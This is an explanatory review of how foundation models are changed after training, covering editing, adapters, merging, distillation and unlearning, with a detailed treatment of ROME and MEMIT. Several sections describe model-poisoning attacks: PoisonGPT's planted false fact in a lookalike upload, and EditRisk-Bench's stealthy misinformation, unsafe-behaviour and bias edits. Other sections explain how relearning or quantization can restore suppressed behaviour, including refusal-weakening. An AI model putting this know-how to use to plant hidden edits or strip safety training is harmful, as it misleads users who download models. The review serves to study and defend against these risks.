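# Model editing, adapters, merging and distillation of foundation models, and their effects on safety

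## Ways to change a trained model without retraining all of it

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses. Language models such as GPT-3 and Llama are the best-known kind. Training one from scratch is so expensive that anyone who wants a somewhat different model usually alters an existing one. They may correct a fact, adapt the model to a field such as medicine or law, combine it with other models, or train a smaller model to copy its behaviour. These changes can affect safety because they can disrupt the training that teaches models to decline harmful requests.

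### Weights, activations and safety training

A neural network receives text as lists of numbers and passes them through a series of stages called layers. A basic layer multiplies its input list x by a table of numbers W, then applies a simple nonlinear function f to produce an output list h, so h = f(Wx). The entries of W are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. The entries of h are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for each input. Language models use more elaborate layers, but these also have weights and activations. Making a lasting change to a model therefore means changing its weights or adding new ones.

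A language model gets its weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous body of text, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers add safety training to make its answers more helpful and harmless. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and training makes the higher-ranked kind more likely. One result is refusal, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) describes RLHF and related methods as a phase after pretraining. Models can also acquire safety during pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) starts from such models and studies whether their safety can be transferred to other models.

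Safety training changes the same weights that store grammar and geography, so someone who later changes those weights for a harmless purpose may weaken refusal without intending to. The ethics statement of *Can Native Safety Travel?* starts from the fact that safety behaviour can change after fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning, the most direct way to change a model, continues training on new examples and can update every weight. Each training step computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would affect the error. Common training algorithms also store two running averages per weight. The weights of a model the size of GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and full fine-tuning needs several times that much memory. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes full fine-tuning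 as extremely expensive at this scale. It presents the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to fixed weights, as an alternative that by its figures cuts the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the use of graphics processors by a factor of three.

Lack of data is the other obstacle. Developers seldom release their training data, partly because it may contain personal information and partly because it gives them a commercial edge. A user with a few hundred examples of a new task can easily overfit the model, so that it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. The model may also lose much of what it learned in pretraining, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A developer can counter forgetting by mixing old data into the new training run, but outsiders do not have that data.

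### Five families of methods

*Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the alternatives to full retraining "learn from model", as opposed to learning from data, and sorts them into tuning, distillation, reuse, meta-learning and editing. It divides most of these families into white-box methods, for people who have the weights, and black-box methods, for people who can only send inputs and read outputs.

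Tuning fits a foundation model to a particular task. It includes full fine-tuning and the use of adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted between the layers of a model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter compresses a layer's activations into a shorter vector, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the original activations. Only the compression and expansion matrices need training. Both methods require access to the model's weights.

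Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs by narrowing the gap between the probabilities the two assign. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture. Zheng and colleagues focus their survey on cases where the teacher's training data is unavailable. One solution is to use a generator network to produce inputs on which the student and teacher disagree as much as possible, then train the student on those inputs. Outputs alone can be enough for distillation, although several methods in the survey also use the teacher's weights or activations.

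Reuse combines several finished models. An ensemble runs all of them on every input and takes a weighted average of their outputs. This doesn't require access to the models' parameters, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Model merging averages the parameters once, which leaves a single model to run. It requires access to every model's parameters and, in its basic form, works only if the models share one architecture.

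Model editing aims to give a model new answers on a chosen set of inputs, called the edit's scope, while leaving its answers to all other inputs unchanged. Locality measures how well an edit preserves those other answers. Some methods change the model's weights directly, so they need access to them. Others store corrections outside the model. SERAC, for instance, stores edits in a cache and uses a small classifier to predict whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small auxiliary model answers instead of the large one. SERAC never changes the large model's weights and needs only its outputs.

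Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that it can learn the next one from little data. MAML, the best-known algorithm, searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task with a handful of examples. Most versions need access to the model's weights, though a few need only to query the model. Meta-learning plays a small part in current work on language models. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques and describes meta-learning at this scale as "functionally replaced" by in-context learning, in which the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had already conceded that, with few examples, meta-learning on foundation models did worse than fine-tuning.

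The families overlap. Zheng and colleagues discuss task vectors, the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from, under both reuse and editing. They classify instruction tuning as "input engineering", although it trains the model's weights on pairs of instructions and answers. In the abstract of the journal version (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025), they mention only fine-tuning, editing and fusion. The family names mostly reflect the purpose of a change, but for safety it is more useful to know which weights changed and by how much.

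Prompts and retrieval, which the survey also places under tuning, change none of the model's weights. A prompt steers the model through its input. Retrieval adds a search component that fetches documents relevant to a question and includes them in the input with it. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish a user's own prompt, which is gone after the request, from a company's standing system prompt or document store, which persists across sessions. Even so, removing the standing prompt restores the original model exactly.

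### Safety in the surveys

Zheng and colleagues discuss security in only one paragraph of their survey, among the open problems at the end. They describe the risk that someone will word a request so that the model produces harmful, biased or offensive content. To address this, they propose RLHF with built-in safety guidelines. Their main concern is the supply of good human annotators, and they suggest using models to reduce the annotators' workload. They do not consider that the techniques in the rest of the survey might undo the effects of RLHF, which adjusts weights that later training can adjust again.

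The survey also mentions attacks in passing. Its claim that black-box access protects a model's owner from attack and misuse is hard to reconcile with a method it reviews a few pages later, which reconstructs training data from a set of models by querying them and then distils their knowledge into a new model.

*A Unifying Perspective on Model Reuse* (Zhou and Ye, 2025) covers much of the same material but organizes it differently. Zhou and Ye assume a public collection of models and describe two steps, selecting a model and then adapting it. They place distillation and lightweight tuning under adaptation during training, merging and retrieval under adaptation at the time of use, and editing under other topics. They have no branch for meta-learning. They discuss safety even less than Zheng and colleagues do, and their one relevant warning is that a model's biases can pass to anything built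 from it. This warning adds a point about inheritance that the misuse paragraph lacks, and it extends naturally to traits other than biases.

Narrower surveys treat the matter more directly. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) devotes a section to editing and unlearning and presents both as lightweight safeguards for privacy and security. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge or behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats merging as a possible risk to alignment and calls for formal guarantees that merging preserves it.

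Afdideh and colleagues come closest to covering all the families of techniques while considering the risks of modification, because they write for people who must document changes to regulated systems. For each technique, they ask how long the change lasts and how much of the model it touches, which both bear on whether anyone can reverse it. Removing a detachable adapter restores the base model, but undoing an update inside the layers requires a saved copy of the old weights. A merged model raises a further difficulty because nobody can trace its behaviour to a single parent model.

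Under the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another firm's model may take on duties like those of a provider. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Afdideh and colleagues repeat an objection by the researchers Hacker and Holweg that such a threshold may miss knowledge editing and activation steering (adding chosen numbers to a model's activations while it runs), which can alter behaviour substantially with almost no compute. The objection seems right on this point, because a small, well-aimed change can matter more than a long training run.

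### Three questions for any modification

Three questions apply to every case that follows. Did the intended change happen? Is the old behaviour gone, or only unexpressed? What else changed?

The intended change is the easiest effect to check, because evaluators can give the changed model the target request and count how often it succeeds. Studies of model editing routinely report this success rate, along with accuracy on paraphrases and the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

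It is much harder to tell whether the old behaviour is gone, because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge and a model that merely stops producing it can give identical answers to every question a tester thought of. How much the difference matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model only through its own interface controls what users can do to it, so suppression may be good enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can train, compress or merge the model, and suppressed behaviour may come back. Researchers have four main kinds of test for whether behaviour has been removed or only suppressed.

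The easiest test is to ask for the same content in other words, in another language, as a multiple-choice question or in the middle of a story. If the model gives its old answer, the change depended on the wording.

Another test is further training. Testers fine-tune the altered model briefly, ideally on material that does not contain the answers they are looking for, and see whether the old knowledge returns, which is called relearning. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* cites work from 2025 in which unlearning suppressed outputs but left the knowledge recoverable, especially by relearning. Because any model learns something from extra training, a fair test compares the altered model with one that never saw the material. If the altered model learns the material much faster, it had retained some of the knowledge. Such a comparison model is rarely available for large models, since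 building one means retraining from scratch without the data, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls impractical at scale.

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. At four bits each, the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 would take about 88 gigabytes instead of 350. Zhou and Ye list quantization as compression, but it can also undo small changes to the weights. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has shifted a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so the shift disappears. If most of the shifts are this small, quantization can bring back the old behaviour without any training, and a user who only wanted a smaller file may do this by accident.

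The remaining test trains a small classifier, or probe, to read the old answer from the model's activations as it processes a relevant question. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the information is still inside the model even though the output no longer shows it. It does not prove that the model uses the information. A powerful probe may also have learned the answer by itself, so careful researchers run the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge.

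A positive result on any of these tests shows that the old behaviour was still there, but a negative result means only that these particular attempts failed. *Can Native Safety Travel?*, which includes an unlearning experiment on hazardous biology, states that its results describe behaviour under the tested protocols and do not guarantee that the knowledge is completely gone.

An edit has too many possible side effects to test them all, so testers have to choose. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities as concerns. Zheng and colleagues criticise the usual check on editing because many evaluations draw their "unrelated" questions from the same distribution as the target. After an edit to one country's capital, for example, a tester might ask about other capitals and find nothing wrong, even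 though the model has become worse at arithmetic. Testers can easily overlook changes in refusal too, because someone correcting a fact about geography has no obvious reason to check whether the model still declines to help with a weapon.

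## Changing one fact with ROME

The standard demonstration of model editing changes a model's answers to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters one matrix in one layer. The paper's project page shows the edit on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. The edited model answers a prompt about travel from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and it suggests places in Rome when asked what is nearby. A false fact makes a better test than a true one, because the model can't have learned it before the edit.

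The two models in the paper, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, are small and old by 2026 standards, but researchers still use ROME as a baseline and as a means of attack.

### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a hidden state, a list of activations that the model carries from layer to layer. At every layer, attention adds information copied from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward network adds the result of processing each token separately.

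Meng and colleagues first looked for the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In the clean run, the experimenter records every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which obscures the subject and makes "Paris" unlikely. In the third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The resulting gain in the probability of "Paris" is the indirect effect of that state.

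They averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, could complete correctly. The right answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. States just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there. At the last subject token, most of the effect came from feed-forward networks (6.6 points at the peak, with ten neighbouring layers restored at once) and little from attention (1.6 points).

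From this they proposed that when the model processes "Tower", its middle feed-forward layers retrieve what it has learned about the Eiffel Tower, and attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward network contains two matrices. The first expands the hidden state, and a nonlinear function turns the result into a vector that Meng and colleagues call the key, k. ROME changes only the second matrix, W, which turns the key into a value, Wk, that the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues interpret the key as representing the subject and the value as carrying properties of that subject.

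Suppose K is a table whose columns are the keys of many subjects, and V is a table of the corresponding values. Meng and colleagues treat W as the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V, in the sense of least squares. This is an assumption, since ordinary training never solves that problem explicitly. It lets them write a new fact into W with a formula instead of further training. The formula needs three ingredients:

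- The key k stands for the Eiffel Tower. The editor runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in the subject, reads the key at the last token and takes the average.
- The value v stands for being in Rome. The editor searches for a vector that makes "Rome" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower stays a tower. The search itself changes no weights.
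- The matrix C = KKᵀ records how strongly keys in ordinary text point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia. (The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.)

The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k = v exactly and otherwise keep W′K as close as possible to V. Exactly one matrix does this:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / d, where d = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

The column v − Wk is the change the editor wants in the layer's output. Multiplying it by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ gives a table of the same shape as W, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Such a table has rank one, hence the method's name. The number d scales the update so that the layer's output for the key k changes by exactly the intended amount.

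Because W is a least-squares solution, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k = v with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk)/d.

### A two-dimensional example

The formula also gives the effect on any other key q, whose output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by the fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / d. If C is the identity matrix and the keys have length 1, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between q and k.

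In a small example, keys and values have two numbers each, and the first number in a value stands for "Paris" and the second for "Rome". The Eiffel Tower has the key k = (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key q = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. If W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), both buildings produce the value (1, 0), which means Paris.

To move the tower to Rome, we set v = (0, 1). The output must change by v − Wk = (−1, 1), and d = 1. The update has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The tower's key now gives (0, 1), as intended. The Louvre's key gives (0.4, 0.6). Its output has moved by 0.6 of the tower's change, and its Rome component is now the larger one, although the edit was not meant to affect the Louvre. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the tower's, gives (0.5, 0) both before and after the edit.

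The factor C⁻¹ accounts for the fact that real keys don't spread evenly in all directions. Suppose k = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that keys in ordinary text lie mostly along the first direction. A key (1, 0) then receives 0.2 of the change and a key (0, 1) receives 0.8, whereas with the identity matrix in place of C each would receive 0.5. ROME therefore protects the directions most common in ordinary text, but it can't protect a subject whose key lies close to the edited one.

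Leaks like this occur in practice. In *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher edited GPT-2 to associate cheese with cow dung instead of milk as its source. The researcher made the same edit separately for several kinds of cheese and checked how each edit affected the others. Every edit lowered the probability of "milk" for all the cheeses, and the edit to "cheddar" affected "cheese" more than "cheddar" itself. In a separate check, the model's answer for the French word "fromage" did not change. The edit had spread to neighbouring keys, which only loosely match the concept of cheese.

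### Three measures of an edit

The three usual measures of an edit are success on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases, and locality, which Meng and colleagues call specificity.

To make the test hard, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one, and paraphrases are scored the same way. To measure locality, they use neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, such as other buildings in Paris, and count how often the true answer remains more probable than the new one. They test neighbours because, as the worked example shows, edits leak to them first. The older zsRE benchmark draws its unrelated facts from a much wider range, and they found it insensitive to this damage.

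| Model and method | Success (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, the same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning one layer taught the model the new fact, but the model also applied it to most of the neighbours. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the edit then failed on about half the paraphrases. ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours.

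The measures are lenient, however, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. ROME's average margin between the two on GPT-2 XL fell from 97.9 points on the edited prompt to 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers who compared generated texts found ROME's output more consistent with the new fact than that of constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

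ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, since Meng and colleagues had traced facts to the middle layers and edits there worked best on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the traced layers were also the best ones to edit for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly and edited each one at several layers in turn.

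Causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. It located many facts in layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

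Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases and neighbours, on GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. This suggests that the pattern is not just a ceiling effect, although edits at nearly every layer scored above 96% and left little variation to predict. They also changed the task, for instance to erasing a fact or strengthening it, to see whether tracing would then predict edit success better. Across all variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

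They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They note that this remains a hypothesis, and that they tested only short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion weights. If they are right, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact is gone, because the edit may have overridden the answer without changing the part of the model that produced it.

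Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. When they traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, they got layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany and read off the model's leading candidates after each layer. The first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39 in the unedited model, while "Germany" led from layer 24 in the edited one. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its usual place, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. These are only a handful of cases, which Benz and colleagues present as exploratory.

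### Facts that follow from the new one

An edited model often fails to draw the conclusions a person would draw from the new fact, such as that Paris has lost a landmark if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers call these implied changes ripple effects. In the LessWrong tests, the new location appeared only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When asked about Rome without those words, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and a suitable prompt about Paris could still make it mention the tower. Likewise, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her through one of her films.

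This happens largely because ROME attaches the new value to the key for one name. A prompt that refers to the same person or building in another way never produces that key, so the model never retrieves the new value. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction and that the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on newer models with questions that require several steps, such as which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B recalled the new fact in 100% of cases but gave the implied final answer in only 21.0%, up from 15.6% before editing. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gained less than three percentage points. The edited Llama answered only 59.4% of the single-step questions in these chains correctly, which explains some of the shortfall.

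Other ways of updating a fact can also leave the old one behind. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used full fine-tuning to teach models invented facts, then trained them on a changed version. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes to both the old and the new. This suggests that testers should also ask a changed model to judge the old answer, not only to supply the new one, although the study isn't direct evidence about ROME.

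### How one edit can wreck a model

Some ROME edits damage far more than neighbouring facts. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of GPT-J, and found that a few of them broke the model. After an edit about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text and scored close to random guessing on standard tasks.

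They detected these cases through perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 70 tokens. Locality scores can miss the damage entirely. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of an Apple product to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score but raised perplexity from roughly 68 to about 6,275. Accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell to 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another edit had a locality score of zero but left the model working normally.

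Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the cause to the number d. They found that the published code mixed two versions of the key when it computed d. One was the averaged key k, from texts with random words before the subject. The other, b, came from the subject with nothing in front of it. The code therefore divided by (C⁻¹k)ᵀb instead of (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

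Usually k and b are similar, so the slip does no harm. They differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, which may be why its activations look unlike those of later tokens, though Yang and colleagues leave the full explanation open. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for destructive ones. In the two-dimensional example, a denominator of 0.004 instead of 1 would make the update 250 times too large and change the Louvre's value from (1, 0) to (−149, 150).

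Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2026 with edits that earlier studies had not used. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". Perplexity rose about fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude. Two comparison edits did not cause this damage, one with the subject "Sri Lanka", which began the prompt but had more than one token, and one with "Germany", which was a single token but appeared mid-sentence.

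The fix is to use the averaged key throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli proposed it independently in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) as R-ROME, and Benz and colleagues confirmed that R-ROME brought every measure for the China edit back to normal. But a model can have normal perplexity even when the edit has failed. When Yang and colleagues applied the consistent key to the destructive cases in GPT-2 XL, the collapse disappeared but only 5.2% of the edits succeeded, because the test prompts still produced the odd first-token key. Success rose to 100% when they put random text in front of each test prompt, which a user is unlikely to do, and the edits still worked on paraphrases in only 16.9% of cases.

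Newer models such as Llama 3 8B avoid this failure because their software places a special marker before the text, so the subject is never the first token. They collapse too if the marker is removed. The corrected formula doesn't solve the separate problem of damage that builds up over many edits.

### Edits made to mislead

Unlike a collapsed model, a clean edit may go unnoticed, and Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the model to the sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. The demonstration changed only one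 fact, in a model that was modest for its time. It worked because people who download a model seldom have a way to check where it came from.

EditRisk-Bench, from May 2026, attempts to measure such risks systematically. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit a model or insert false knowledge into its context, but can't retrain it. They combine existing datasets into about 6,900 test cases. Most concern misinformation, 800 concern unsafe behaviour, and 127 concern bias about attributes such as race or religion. The main experiments use Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

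ROME, MEMIT and Knowledge Neurons change the model's weights, IKE puts the false fact and some examples into the prompt, and WISE stores new knowledge in a side memory. The table gives results for single-step misinformation on Llama 3 8B. Before any edit, the model gave the false answer in 22.0% of cases.

| Method | Gave the false answer (%) | Carried it to related questions (%) | Kept unrelated answers (%) |
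|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 21.1 | 21.4 | 95.8 |
| ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| IKE | 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 |
| WISE | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that in-context methods are more effective attacks than changes to the weights. That conclusion depends on counting WISE as an in-context method, but Benz and colleagues group it with methods that keep an external store. IKE, which does work through the prompt, had a lower success rate than ROME on all three models. The distinction matters for safety because an edited weight, unlike a prompt, stays in every copy of the model file.

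The larger models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, adopted 87% to 95% of the false facts, but only through methods that supply information at the time of use. Nobody edited their weights, so these results show how readily the models accept information they are given.

On this benchmark, commonsense falsehoods were easier to insert than obscure ones. Edits that mirrored real changes in the world also reached the implied answer more often than invented ones, which Mao and colleagues attribute to plausibility. But the number of steps in each question may explain some of the gap, since three quarters of the real-world chains had only two steps, while most of the invented ones had three or more.

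How hard such edits are to notice depends on the test. Five successive misinformation edits with ROME lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes/no questions and from 85.2% to 83.9% on textual inference. Its score on grade-school mathematics stayed at 99.6%, which is surprisingly high for a model of this size. Mao and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the edits are stealthy, and they are for a tester who runs only general benchmarks. But on the paper's locality measure, ROME preserved only 41.7% of unrelated answers. A tester who asks about topics close to the edit has a fair chance of noticing a problem if they can guess what the attacker chose to edit.

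Detection without such a guess is less reliable. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier on outputs and internal activations that recognised ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but it did poorly on editing methods it had not been trained on. They also found weight edits hard to undo without the original model. Anyone with a trusted copy of the original can easily find a ROME edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other, which shows a change to a single matrix, so the people most at risk are those who have only the altered file.

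### Edits made to correct

Defenders of editing can point to some evidence that the same tools repair models. On the zsRE benchmark, Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 10,000 factual statements, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on the inserted statements rose from 22.2% to 99.8%, and accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. EditRisk-Bench also tests real-world changes, which resemble legitimate updates. For these changes, ROME installed the new fact in every case on four of five models and in 57.3% of cases on Mistral 7B. But the models' final answers to questions that built on those facts were right only 42% to 55% of the time.

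This shortfall hurts an honest editor more than an attacker spreading a false claim, who may need the model to answer only one question wrongly. Someone correcting the location of a company's headquarters also wants the model to get the country, time zone and applicable law right. For facts that change often, putting the current document into the model's context is usually safer, because the correction is visible and easy to withdraw.

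The evidence on toxic output comes from a different kind of edit. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues located the layer most involved in a harmful answer and tuned its weights for a few steps on a single example. They reported less harmful output with limited effect on general performance. They also argued that ordinary safety training may only suppress the activation of toxic parameters, while their edit changed those parameters to some extent. A relearning test would check that claim more rigorously.

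## Thousands of edits to one model

A model in use may need thousands of corrections, and ROME makes them one at a time. Later in 2022, Meng and colleagues published MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), which writes many facts in one update and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Researchers have since tested MEMIT and its successors with up to 20,000 edits to one model, but most of these methods stop working or ruin the model well before that.

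### From one fact to a batch

Like ROME, MEMIT treats a feed-forward matrix W as a store of keys and values. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value. With thousands of new facts, exact constraints can force very large changes to the matrix, so MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones.

Suppose the columns of K are keys from ordinary text, the columns of K₁ are the keys of the subjects to edit, and the columns of V₁ are the values those subjects should now produce. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, write the objective, modelled on MEMIT's, as finding the matrix W′ that minimises

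λ‖W′K − WK‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in a table. The first term measures how far the outputs for old keys move, and the second measures how far the new facts fall short of their targets. The number λ sets the balance between them.

To solve this, let Δ = W′ − W be the update, R = V₁ − WK₁ the gap to close, and C = KKᵀ the same matrix that ROME uses. Setting the derivative to zero gives λΔC + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0, so

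Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single new fact, this is ROME's formula with d + λ in place of d. The edit then closes only d/(d + λ) of the gap, or 80% when d = 1 and λ = 0.25. MEMIT applies such updates to several consecutive layers, each of which supplies part of the total change.

An editor can write many facts as a batch, in one update, or as a sequence, with each update starting from the model the previous one produced. In a sequence, a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. In the Eiffel Tower example, moving the tower to Rome also changed the Louvre's value from (1, 0), which means Paris, to (0.4, 0.6). If the editor then uses ROME again to put the Louvre back in Paris, the Louvre's key gives (1, 0) again. But the tower's key now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the second edit has undone about a third of the first.

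A batch edit can meet both requirements at once. The matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) gives (0, 1) for the tower and (1, 0) for the Louvre. But it also changes the output for the key (0, 1), which belongs to neither building, from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, −0.75). Storing conflicting values for similar keys in one matrix disturbs its outputs for other keys.

Most large tests combine the two arrangements. A run of 10,000 edits typically consists of 100 batches of 100 facts, one after another.

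### What builds up in a sequence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to apply 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds. After each round they measured edit success and tested general ability with GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both held up at first, fell quickly after about 1,000 edits and were almost gone by 2,000.

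In a longer run of 10,000 edits, MEMIT's success rate was 62.3% on CounterFact but 0.08% on zsRE. The gap comes from the scoring. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model ranks the new answer above the old one, so a broken model that ranks the two at random scores about 50%. On zsRE, the right answer has to be the model's first choice. The unedited model already gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, so the edits made the model worse on the facts they were meant to add. A score of 0.08% is about 8 facts in 10,000, so most of the 100 edits in the latest round must also have failed.

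Models that still work can also lose earlier edits. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) updated models weekly with new cancer trial results and kept retesting them on earlier updates. MEMOIR, which stores edits in a side memory, raised accuracy by 48 percentage points just after each update but later lost 32 of those points.

Each update adds to the edited matrix, so after n updates it is W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ, and nothing in the method makes the additions cancel out. In one layer of GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues saw a standard measure of the matrix's size grow about two-hundredfold over 10,000 MEMIT edits, from 105.5 to 20,947. Xu and colleagues found that the condition number also rises. This is the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix stretches any input it doesn't erase. When it is high, small errors in the input can become large errors in the output.

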